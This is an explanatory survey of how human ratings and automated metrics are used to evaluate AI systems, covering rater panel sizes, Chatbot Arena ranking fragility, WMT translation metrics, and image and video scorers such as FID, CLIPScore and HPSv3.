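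For each item, the simulator uses a distribution fitted to real ratings to draw the share of people who would choose each label. From those shares, it draws labels for K human raters. It draws model A's labels from the same shares, so A imitates people perfectly. For model B, it first mixes random noise into the shares, with noise making up 30% of the mixture in the main results. A is therefore better by construction, and the researchers wanted to find how many ratings a statistical test needs to detect this. They ran the simulation 1,000 times per setting and compared the results with simulations in which the two models did not differ.

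They fitted the simulator to five datasets:

- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 people rated for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items, which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
- JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 are two questions about the same 2,000 tweets, with five raters per tweet.

The best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on how the researchers scored the models. Accuracy measures only whether a model's most common label matches the most common human label. On four of the five datasets, it gave its clearest result with one or two raters per item. Total variation compares the share of responses each label received, so it distinguishes a comment that 60% of people call toxic from one that 90% do. It needed only 250 to 1,000 ratings in total and gave its clearest results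 with 40 to 240 raters per item.

Small panels give poor estimates of the share of people who would choose a label. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, three raters estimate that share with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 3) = 0.28. The error is 0.15 with ten raters and 0.05 with a hundred. If models are instead scored by how often their majority label matches the human one, adding raters can make it harder to tell a good model from a noisier one. Moderate noise often leaves the most common label unchanged, so with many raters the noisier model matches the human label almost as often as the better model does.

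*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's summary of the study, concludes that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This advice applies when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. Even then, it depends on the statistical method, because the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item.

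With the largest panels, a fixed number of ratings covers very few items. On D3code, 1,000 ratings at 140 per item cover about seven. The simulator mixes the same proportion of noise into every item, but a real system may fail only on certain kinds of prompt, which a sample of seven could easily miss. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

They had also assumed that ratings of different items were independent, although in practice one person rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In the Toxicity data, the same people rated comments in batches of 20, so one lenient rater could affect 20 items. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

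### Repeating old listening tests

If individual ratings are this noisy, a new panel might rank the same systems differently. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) tested this with recordings from competitions held between 2008 and 2020 and from an open-source speech toolkit. The study used 38 samples from each of 187 systems, counting natural speech as a system, and 304 new listeners each rated one sample per system from 1 to 5.

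Agreement between listeners was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50), but within each competition, the new system averages correlated with the old ones at 0.91 to 0.98. The correlations for single recordings were lower, at 0.55 to 0.87. Each system's new average was based on about 304 ratings, enough to cancel much of the listeners' random error. The new listeners were native Japanese speakers rating English speech, so the rankings also stayed similar with a different audience.

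The scores were less stable. In one competition, the typical gap between a system's old and new averages reached 0.77 points on the five-point scale. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this change to the different set of systems rated in the same test. A mean opinion score of 4.0 in one test may therefore not indicate the same quality as a 4.0 in another.

### Rankings from public votes

Public leaderboards have far more votes than most listening tests, but the top systems can be very close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated how few votes they could remove from Chatbot Arena to change which model ranked first. Testing every subset would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed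 the top-ranked model.

Both votes were surprising losses by one of the two leading models, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such votes count heavily in fitting a Bradley–Terry model, because each vote affects a model's estimated strength in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. A loss by a model with a 95% predicted chance of winning counts as 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

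| Source of votes | Votes removed to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues tested the worst case by removing the two votes whose loss would change the leader. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The result therefore shows that the top two models were practically tied, not that the whole ranking is arbitrary, and the votes barely support listing one above the other. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench rankings are harder to overturn because the benchmark uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. However, they also find that rankings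 are harder to overturn when the gaps between models are larger, and MT-bench has only six models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three collections of votes in which roughly 30–40% were draws. Leaderboard rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good and move their scores closer together. The researchers predicted each vote in order from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings. Ignoring draws when updating improved the predictions by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the results to be predicted. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

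Draws seem to depend more on the question than on the models. When GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity, those rated easiest were 1.37 times as likely to end in a draw, and those rated most objective were 1.35 times as likely. How close the two models' ratings were had almost no connection with draws. If both models correctly name the capital of France, for example, the voter learns little about which is better. However, discarding draws improves prediction only slightly, and the difficulty ratings came from a language model, so there is a stronger case for writing harder prompts than for discarding draws.

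### Error or taste

Two common explanations for disagreement among raters are error and differences in taste. If each output has a true quality that people perceive imperfectly, averaging enough ratings will recover the true order, but no single order is right for everyone if careful people want different things.

Several studies suggest that raters disagree at least partly because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators preferred different answers in about 39% of the pairs in a 10,000-pair dataset, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) sorts readers of AI stories into two main types, one made up largely of lay readers who value accessible and varied language. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the argument to experts and treats their disagreement as something to study instead of an annotation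 fault.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the general readers' low kappa to diverse tastes, but readers choosing almost at random, with a slight lean towards the AI, would also produce a kappa near zero. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can have the same people judge the same pairs twice. If people repeat their own choices much more often than they match one another's, their tastes probably differ. If the two rates are similar, random error can explain most of the disagreement.

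When groups of raters have different tastes, a single ranking can depend on who was recruited. Suppose readers who like plain prose choose system A over system B 70% of the time, and readers who like ornate prose choose A 20% of the time. If 80% of the panel prefers plain prose and the rest prefers ornate prose, A wins 60% of the votes. If only 40% prefers plain prose, A wins 40%. Collecting more votes makes each figure more precise but doesn't remove the difference between them. Separate rankings for the two groups would be more useful, but if the groups differed only by chance, splitting the votes would just make both rankings noisier.

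### What people prefer and what is correct

People sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examines 2,143 pairs of answers to mathematical prompts, using two language models to check correctness and keeping only cases where the models agreed. In 23% of the pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong. Users chose the right answer in 74% of those pairs. They tended to choose the wrong one when the prompt involved complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes or square roots.

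Users' knowledge affects what they notice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes two cases in which a user picked the answer with the most factual errors. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

Users in *Search Arena* (2025) favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), by contrast, people preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list lowered an answer's win rate by about 10 percentage points. Readers can see such a mismatch in the answer itself, but they have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim.

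## Translation metrics tested against human raters

Translation researchers have the longest record of testing automated scorers against human raters. The WMT conference offers human ratings going back to 2008, and every year its organisers rank scorers by how closely they match a new set of human ratings. In the latest round, presented in October 2026, the best language-model judges beat the older metrics both at ranking whole systems and at comparing translations of the same passage. In 2025 they led only at ranking whole systems, and simple comparisons with a reference translation did better on single passages.

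### How a campaign works

In each campaign, competing systems translate the same texts and people rate the translations. Metric developers score the same translations and submit their scores before the human ratings are complete. WMT (2026) set a deadline of 2 August and expected the ratings in about September. Until then, its website compared submissions only with a rough substitute for the human ratings, computed from simple metrics, so that teams could catch a faulty file. Teams therefore could not tune their metrics to the new ratings, although many had trained them on older ones.

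In 2026, raters saw three systems' translations of a passage together, with the surrounding document, and marked errors before scoring each translation from 0 to 100. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 annotation items and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems. Only 19% of the translated passages received more than one annotation, so most scores come from a single rater and are noisier than an average of several ratings would be.

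In 2025, professional translators wrote the reference translations from scratch for 14 of the 16 language pairs. In 2026, the references were machine translations that people had edited or a program had selected.

The organisers measured agreement with human ratings for each language pair and averaged the results. To turn the averages into ranks, they went down the list from the best scorer and started a new rank whenever a scorer differed significantly from one above it in the current rank (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). This method can put two statistically indistinguishable scorers in different ranks. The organisers also entered dummy scorers, including one that used only the source text and another that used only the translation. If either placed well, the test would be measuring something other than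 the ability to judge translations.

### How trained metrics displaced BLEU

COMET and MetricX are both neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained to predict human ratings. COMET-22, the version WMT uses as a baseline, computes its score from embeddings of the source, the translation and the reference. Its developers trained it mainly on direct assessments from the 2017 to 2019 campaigns. COMETKiwi is its counterpart that does not use a reference.

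MetricX-25 is a version of Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, modified to output a number instead of text. Its developers trained it in two stages on ratings from 2015 to 2023. The first stage used direct assessments, standardised to put them on a common scale. The second mixed unstandardised direct assessments with MQM scores. Each training example was labelled with its rating type, so the metric can predict either type.

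Unlike BLEU, these metrics can score a good paraphrase highly and learn which errors people penalise most. The organisers' report on the 2022 campaign had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title. By 2024 many of the competing translations came from large language models, and that year's report had "Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?" in its title. According to *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), MetricX-24 and xCOMET, a successor to COMET that also marks errors, are among the strongest metrics for such translations.

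### The 2025 and 2026 results

The 2026 figures below come from *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models that reprints the WMT organisers' results for selected scorers. They cover eight language pairs that the organisers had marked as priorities, out of 21 in WMT (2026). The 2025 figures cover the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

| Scorer | Type | Systems, 2025 | Items, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Items, 2026 |
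|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | judge | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4.1 | judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| chrF | character overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on word pieces | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| BERTScore | embeddings | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
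| MetricX-25 | trained | 0.711 | 0.530 | – | – |
| COMET-22 | trained | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | trained, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The system columns give soft pairwise accuracy. The 2025 item column gives the share of pairs that a scorer ordered correctly, counting ties. The 2026 item column gives the correlation between the scorer's and the human raters' score differences for translations of the same passage. The texts and languages differed between the two years, so the 2025 and 2026 numbers can't be compared.

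In 2026, chrF, a formula that counts shared sequences of characters, came within 0.034 of the best judge in agreement with human raters on whole systems, but trailed it by 0.135 on single passages. Using a judge instead of chrF therefore helps a developer less in choosing between systems than in finding bad translations.

A judge's agreement with human raters also depends on the model it is built on. In *Hy-MT3*'s results table, a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697 over the two measures, behind chrF at 0.746 and COMET-22 at 0.736. This contradicts the paper's claim that every evaluator based on a language model clearly beats conventional metrics. Tencent's own scorer, TransRubric, leads the table with an average of 0.832, against 0.830 for the top official entry. Both use Gemini 3.6 Flash, and TransRubric was not an official entry, so its 0.002 lead is weak evidence that it is better.

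In 2025, Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3 ranked translation systems well, but their accuracy on pairs of individual translations was oddly low, at 0.352 and 0.368. Random guessing would probably have scored higher. A dummy scorer that reads only the source gives all translations of the same source the same score, so it ties every pair. Its accuracy was 0.193, which suggests that the raters tied about 19% of pairs. A scorer that guessed at random and never tied would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. If the two judges really ordered individual translations worse than chance, they would not have ranked the systems well.

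Ties may explain the contradiction. When a judge gives several translations the same round number, such as 85, it ties pairs that a person separated on a 100-point slider, and each such tie counts as an error. The organisers' adjustment for ties can add ties to a scorer's output but cannot remove them. Lavie and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they point to harder and longer texts, fewer passages per language pair and a wider range of languages. The 2026 measure does not count a tie as a plain error, which may have helped the judges, but the models, languages and references changed at the same time.

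People also find it hard to judge translations of a single passage. *Hy-MT3* describes a test in which ten annotators who had majored in English scored three translations of each of 217 texts. On average, they matched the experts' preference on 54.7% of pairs, while TransRubric matched it on 59.9% and beat seven of the ten. The experts produced their reference scores by revising the annotators' scores, which should have favoured the annotators. TransRubric's scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, against 15.6 points across the ten people. This compares one program's repeatability with disagreement among different people, so it is not evidence that the program is more accurate.

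### Tuned systems, weak references and small leads

COMET-22 (0.709) and MetricX-25 (0.711) trailed even BLEU (0.770) in ranking the 2025 systems, partly because some developers had tuned their systems to score well on such metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and MetricX-25 to 0.756, while the scores for GPT-4.1 and chrF barely changed. COMET-22's gap behind chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuning accounts for most of it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on automatic metrics, warned that its ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations.

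Overlap metrics have another weakness: they depend on the quality of the reference translation. In 2025 the raters also scored the references. The reference alone ranked first in five language pairs, but about ten systems matched or beat it in English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German. For BLEU and chrF, agreement with the raters on system rankings was about 0.15 lower in the three pairs with weak references than in the five with strong ones. For several small judges that don't use a reference, it was up to 0.20 higher. Part of the judges' gain may come from the large amount of training text available in Russian, Chinese and German.

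Lavie and colleagues also calculated how large one system's lead over another must be before human raters are likely to confirm it. A lead of 3.0 BLEU points gave an 80% chance that human ratings also put the system significantly ahead. A lead of 0.87 points gave an 80% chance of passing a significance test on the BLEU scores themselves. Human raters may therefore not confirm a statistically significant gain of one BLEU point. The same two thresholds were 0.017 and 0.0041 for COMET-22, and 6.1 and 1.5 points for GPT-4.1. For all three scorers, the lead that human raters would probably confirm was about three to four times the lead that would probably pass a significance test on the scores.

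### Accuracy of meaning against fluency

Researchers distinguish a translation's adequacy, which is how faithfully it conveys the source's meaning, from its fluency, which is how well it reads. A translation can do well on one and poorly on the other. MQM adds together the penalties for both kinds of error, so a metric's place in a WMT ranking can depend on which kind varies more among the systems tested.

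Suppose three translation systems average 1, 3 and 5 penalty points for errors of meaning (adequacy), and 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6 for awkward or ungrammatical wording (fluency). Their totals are 3.4, 5.0 and 6.6, so the overall ranking matches the adequacy ranking and reverses the fluency ranking. A metric could therefore order every pair of systems correctly by measuring adequacy perfectly, whereas a perfect measure of fluency would get every pair wrong.

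Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One*, found a milder conflict between adequacy and fluency in five sets of WMT ratings from 2023 and 2024. The two ratings ranked 26% to 33% of system pairs in opposite orders, so a metric can agree with only one of them on those pairs. The systems' adequacy scores had about three times the variance of their fluency scores, so the overall human ranking matched the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs and the fluency ranking on 76%. Testing metrics against the overall ranking therefore favoured those that measure adequacy.

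Some of this lean towards adequacy is deliberate, because experts may consider errors of meaning more serious and penalise them more heavily. The rest comes from the particular systems in the test. To separate the two causes, Shayegh and colleagues divided the variation between systems by the variation within each system. Doubling every adequacy penalty would leave this ratio unchanged. The ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the systems differed more in adequacy even after accounting for the heavier penalties.

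They then regrouped existing translations into artificial systems that differed as much as possible in one quality, keeping the same raters and penalties. When the systems were built to differ in fluency, the overall ranking matched the fluency ranking on 82% of pairs and the adequacy ranking on only 62%.

*Mind Which Bird You Favour* disputes this remedy. Real systems may differ more in adequacy, in which case removing the imbalance would make the test less realistic, and nobody knows the true distribution. The artificial systems also have unrealistically uniform scores, which distorts the p-values behind soft pairwise accuracy. The paper keeps the real systems and gives them unequal weights instead. It describes the balance of a test by

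β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

with both variances taken across the weighted systems. By the variances that Shayegh and colleagues published, β was 0.84 for English–German in 2023 and 0.69 in 2024. The user picks a target, and an algorithm finds the weights closest to equal that reach it. A target far from the natural balance puts most of the weight on a few systems, which makes the result less trustworthy.

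Changing β reordered several versions of MetricX and xCOMET on the 2023 Chinese–English data but had little effect on the 2024 English–German data. The researchers chose these two cases to illustrate both outcomes, so the cases do not show how often the order changes. They also found that removing systems at random can reorder the metrics, mostly for reasons other than the balance between adequacy and fluency. A narrow win in one campaign is therefore weak evidence that a metric will win with other systems.

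The right balance between faithfulness and naturalness depends on the use. A publisher of drug leaflets needs the meaning to be right, while a publisher of novels also needs good prose. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* suggests that users write a few pairs of translations, one slightly more faithful and the other slightly more natural, and decide which they prefer in each pair. They then adjust β until the test gives higher scores to metrics that make the same choices. Standard metrics may be a poor guide for literature in any case. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* cites a review in which overlap metrics broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of seven studies of literary translation by language models. It also cites findings that reference-free metrics give higher scores to literal translations of idioms.

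### Languages with little training data

Trained metrics learn from past human ratings, which cover few of the world's languages. Lavie and colleagues note that these metrics tend to give lower and more variable scores to translations into languages with few resources. In the 2025 test, two language pairs, English–Italian and English–Maasai, had no reference translations. Averaged over both pairs, COMETKiwi had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.517, hardly better than the 0.501 of the dummy metric, which ignores the translation. GPT-4.1 reached 0.725, and the best entry, which prompted a smaller version of the same model, reached 0.764.

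Several systems in that campaign also produced the wrong language or script, such as standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested whether scorers could identify the translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured this with F1, which is high only if a scorer flags most of the bad translations and few others.

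| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| Dummy that reads only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic scores are less impressive than they look, because many scorers got exactly 76%, the same as the dummy scorer. A scorer that flagged every translation as bad would also get 76% if about 61% of them were bad, so Claude 4's 77% is unimpressive. The figures are also a best case, because the organisers chose each scorer's cutoff using the human ratings.

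Ordinary tests contain too few severe failures, such as empty outputs or text in the wrong language, to expose problems in how scorers handle them. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) therefore built a test set that includes these failures and covers a wider range of quality than the WMT entries. Other special test sets in the 2025 campaign showed that scorers can reward fluent text unrelated to the source and that they have systematic gender biases.

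Averaging a metric over many languages adds another error. Suppose a serious mistake lowers a metric's score by 0.10 in German but only 0.02 in Maasai. A system with one such mistake in German would rank below a system with two in Maasai. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of matched quality in different languages and found that the scores depended on the language. Averages over languages disagreed with human judgement, and the paper proposes putting each language's scores on a common scale before averaging.

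Unfamiliar subject matter causes similar trouble. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on chemical texts, a field absent from the metrics' training data. The metrics' agreement with people was 0.78 to 0.83, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.96. Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing the two figures whenever researchers test metrics across fields.

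A study of a less common language may have the money to rate only three translation systems, and matching the human ranking of three systems is weak evidence that a metric works. Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that scored at random would match the human order one time in six. With six systems, the chance would be 1 in 720. If a study of three systems tried ten such metrics with independent errors, the chance that at least one matched perfectly would be 84%. With three systems and normally distributed scores, a metric unrelated to quality would also reach a Pearson correlation above 0.95 about one time in ten. A study with three systems can still test a metric on single sentences, since 300 sentences give 900 pairs of translations to compare, but the result may not carry over to systems that make other kinds of mistakes.

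## Image, video and speech metrics tested against people

Nobody can list all the pictures that would suit the prompt "a dog on a beach", so some image metrics compare a large set of generated images with a large set of photographs. Others score each image by how well it fits its prompt or how likely people are to prefer it. Video and speech metrics follow similar designs. In recent tests, many popular metrics did poorly on outputs unlike those their developers had used, and the standard distance metric for image generators sometimes ranked less realistic images above more realistic ones.

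### Distances between sets of images

That standard metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in 2017. To compute it, a developer passes thousands of photographs and thousands of generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers called features. The developer summarises each set of images as a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, using only the average of each feature and the covariances, which describe how the features vary separately and together. FID is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one Gaussian into the other.

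The formula is easiest to derive for a single feature. Suppose the photographs have mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and the generated images have μ_g and σ_g. The shortest route shifts and stretches the first bell curve, moving each point x to

T(x) = μ_g + (σ_g / σ_r)(x − μ_r)

The point therefore travels

x − T(x) = (μ_r − μ_g) + (1 − σ_g / σ_r)(x − μ_r)

Squaring this and averaging over all points removes the cross term, because x − μ_r averages zero. What remains is

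distance = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

With many features, the means become vectors and the variances become covariance matrices Σ_r and Σ_g. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the general form:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike.

Suppose a feature is 0 for every cat photo and 10 for every dog photo, and the reference set has equal numbers of each. The feature's mean and standard deviation are both 5.

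| Generated set | Feature values | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly flawed cats and dogs | 1 and 11 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Only cat–dog blends | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Only perfect cats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The perfect cats are the best individual images but get the worst score because the set has no dogs. This penalty is useful for comparing generators, since one that can draw only cats is a poor generator of pets. For the same reason, a distance between sets can't rank single outputs. One image has no spread, and if a developer scored it as a set of one, the blend would beat the perfect cat.

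FID also cannot distinguish sets that have the same means and covariances. A generator whose feature values followed a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 would get a perfect 0, although about two-thirds of its images would fall between cat and dog. Other weaknesses come from the network. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIG* that a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore fine texture, so waxy fur may barely change the features. *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025) cites evidence that matching the mix of object classes in the reference set can lower FID without improving the images.

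### Where FID and viewers disagree

Some image generators get better (lower) FID scores than real photographs, even though their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) compared two sets of real photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators report about 1.5 or less.

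Lee and Kim increased the number of steps that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, takes to make each picture. Its scores improved on ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, but its FID against COCO, a set of everyday photographs, worsened. They split the FID distance into separate directions in feature space, and about two-thirds of the increase lay along one direction, from cluttered scenes, which are common in COCO, to simple pictures of a single subject. The generated images had drifted towards the simple pictures. FID correctly detected a difference from the reference photographs, but the difference was not a loss of quality. However, ImageReward is itself an automated scorer, so this result does not show that a human panel would have preferred the images made with more steps.

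Xu and colleagues compared FID with human judgments in two studies. The first used a public dataset in which viewers had rated how real each image looked. The researchers sorted the images into 24 groups by rating and measured each group's distance from a set of 1,000 photographs. The distance should fall as realism rises, so the correlation should be negative, but FID's was +0.27. In the second study, 24 people made 4,800 choices between images from different sources, picking the one with the more realistic texture. FID's correlation with the resulting ranking was +0.47, and its Kendall's tau is consistent with nine sources and 23 of their 36 pairs ranked in the wrong order.

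This test put FID at a disadvantage because it used only 1,000 photographs. Estimating the covariances of 2,048 features from so few images leaves a lot of error, and developers normally use tens of thousands. Xu and colleagues also designed a competing metric, TRIG, to measure texture, which is what they asked viewers about in the second study. TRIG's correlation was −0.75 in both studies. But FID had also done poorly in earlier work. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which FID underrated diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, on pictures of faces.

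Changing the network or the distance formula does not reliably solve the problem. CMMD replaces Inception with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and drops the assumption that features follow a Gaussian distribution. Its correlation with viewers' judgments was −0.68 in the second study, which is fairly good because lower CMMD is better, but +0.04 in the first. When Xu and colleagues applied six set distances to twelve generators, five different generators ranked first on at least one distance. The generator with the best FID came eleventh on CMMD.

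One response is to combine several networks. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* proposes a score based on six of them, but warns that the score does not replace human evaluation. Another response is to take the prompts into account, since FID ignores them. A generator that drew a cat for every dog request and a dog for every cat request could have a perfect FID. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) introduces a version of FID that compares images given their prompts. The paper reports that this version ranked generators with 91.1% accuracy, the highest of the metrics tested.

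### Fit between prompt and picture

CLIPScore measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP converts the prompt and the image into vectors, and the score depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The metric works well for checking whether an image contains an object such as a dog, but less well for checking composition. Given the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere", it may score an image of a blue cube on a red sphere about as highly as a correct image.

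VQAScore turns the prompt into a question for a vision-language model, such as "Does this image show a red cube on a blue sphere?" The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes". This uses the model's ability to interpret the whole sentence, and developers can upgrade the metric by substituting a newer model.

VQAScore does better than CLIPScore on long prompts. In *TIT-Score* (2025), people ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image second among the generators tested, while VQAScore ranked it third and CLIPScore ninth. However, VQAScore's agreement with people depends heavily on the test, ranging from 0.25 to 0.62 across eight datasets in *DynEval* (2026).

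### Scorers trained on viewers' choices

PickScore, unlike CLIPScore and VQAScore, learns directly from people's preferences. It is a CLIP model further trained on about 500,000 choices between pairs of images, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as chatbot reward models. The Human Preference Score (HPS) series follows the same approach. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), HPSv3 uses a larger vision-language model and about a million comparisons, with guidelines that cover both beauty and faithfulness to the prompt.

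*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested these scorers on 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators. Three professional annotators judged each pair. A scorer that guessed at random would be right half the time.

| Scorer | Underlying model | Trained on human preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | no | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | yes | 54.0% |
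| HPSv2 | CLIP | yes | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | 58.3% |
| PickScore | CLIP | yes | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 60.2% |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so CLIPScore did no better than guessing and the top four are too close to rank. The best language-model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 74.4%. Arena reports that its own image reward model beats the other single-image scorers on this test by more than nine points.

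Training on preferences clearly helped the scorers built on CLIP, but the evidence is weaker for those built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Hu and colleagues asked that model which image was better, it was right 50.4% of the time. VQAScore, which uses the same model's probability of answering "yes" for each image separately, reached 58.3% without preference data. Most of HPSv3's advantage over the direct question could therefore come from scoring images one at a time, which also avoids any bias towards the first or second image.

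These accuracies understate how well the scorers would do on ordinary pairs. Before collecting human ratings, Hu and colleagues ran nine language-model judges on every pair and discarded those on which at least 90% of verdicts agreed. They then used the human ratings to remove pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. The remaining pairs were hard for machines but easy for people, who agreed with one another 95.3% of the time. MMRB2 is therefore better for comparing scorers than for estimating how often they will be wrong in practice.

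The scorers are also less accurate on data that differs from their training data. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), HPSv3 judged 74.0% of pairs correctly in its own test set but only 59.4% in MMRB2. PickScore fell from 63.8% to 57.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that scorers trained on images from older generators are less accurate on newer images, although the filtering must account for some of the drop.

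*VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two scorers whose ranking reversed when the dataset changed. FGA-BLIP2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores on EvalMuse, a dataset its developers introduced with it, and 0.45 on another dataset, RichHF. ImageDoctor had correlations of 0.28 on EvalMuse and 0.71 on RichHF. EvalMuse scores cover only fit to the prompt, while RichHF scores also count visual flaws, so a developer choosing between the two scorers needs to know which kind of score matters.

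As with translation, a scorer can rank systems well but individual outputs badly. *MIBE* (2026) tested a scorer for images that show several specified people or objects interacting. The scorer ranked six generators exactly as people did. But in 139 pairs where the usually weaker generator had made the better image, the scorer rated that image higher only 62 times. A scorer that always rated the stronger generator's image higher would have got all 139 pairs wrong and still ranked the generators correctly.

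### Video: motion and consistency

The video counterpart of FID is the Fréchet Video Distance, or FVD, which takes its features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions. It shares FID's limits, and it also barely penalised flicker in experiments cited by Lee and Kim. Researchers distorted real videos either the same way in every frame or differently in each, and the second method made the videos flicker. The look of individual frames contributed more than flicker to the distance measured with I3D's features, whereas flicker contributed more when the features came from a newer network, VideoMAE-v2.

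Other metrics give each video separate scores for qualities such as smooth motion or a stable background. *DynaCue* (2026) tested scores from the toolkits VBench, VideoScore and EvalCrafter on three collections of human judgements. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of videos that viewers had judged differently and counted how often each score detected the difference. In one collection, VideoFeedback, they compared videos rated 2 for consistency over time with videos rated 3, matching the groups on generator, visual quality and amount of motion.

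A different score did best in each collection. VideoScore's measure of consistency over time detected the difference in 95% of samples from the Pika collection but in none from RewardBench, where people had compared the motion in two videos made from the same prompt. VBench's measure of smooth motion detected it in 93.5% of samples from RewardBench but only 20% from VideoFeedback. The researchers analysed only the first 16 frames, under two seconds of video, while viewers rated whole clips, so later faults may have affected only the human ratings. But both measures' results varied so much between collections that a good result on one collection is weak evidence of a good result on another.

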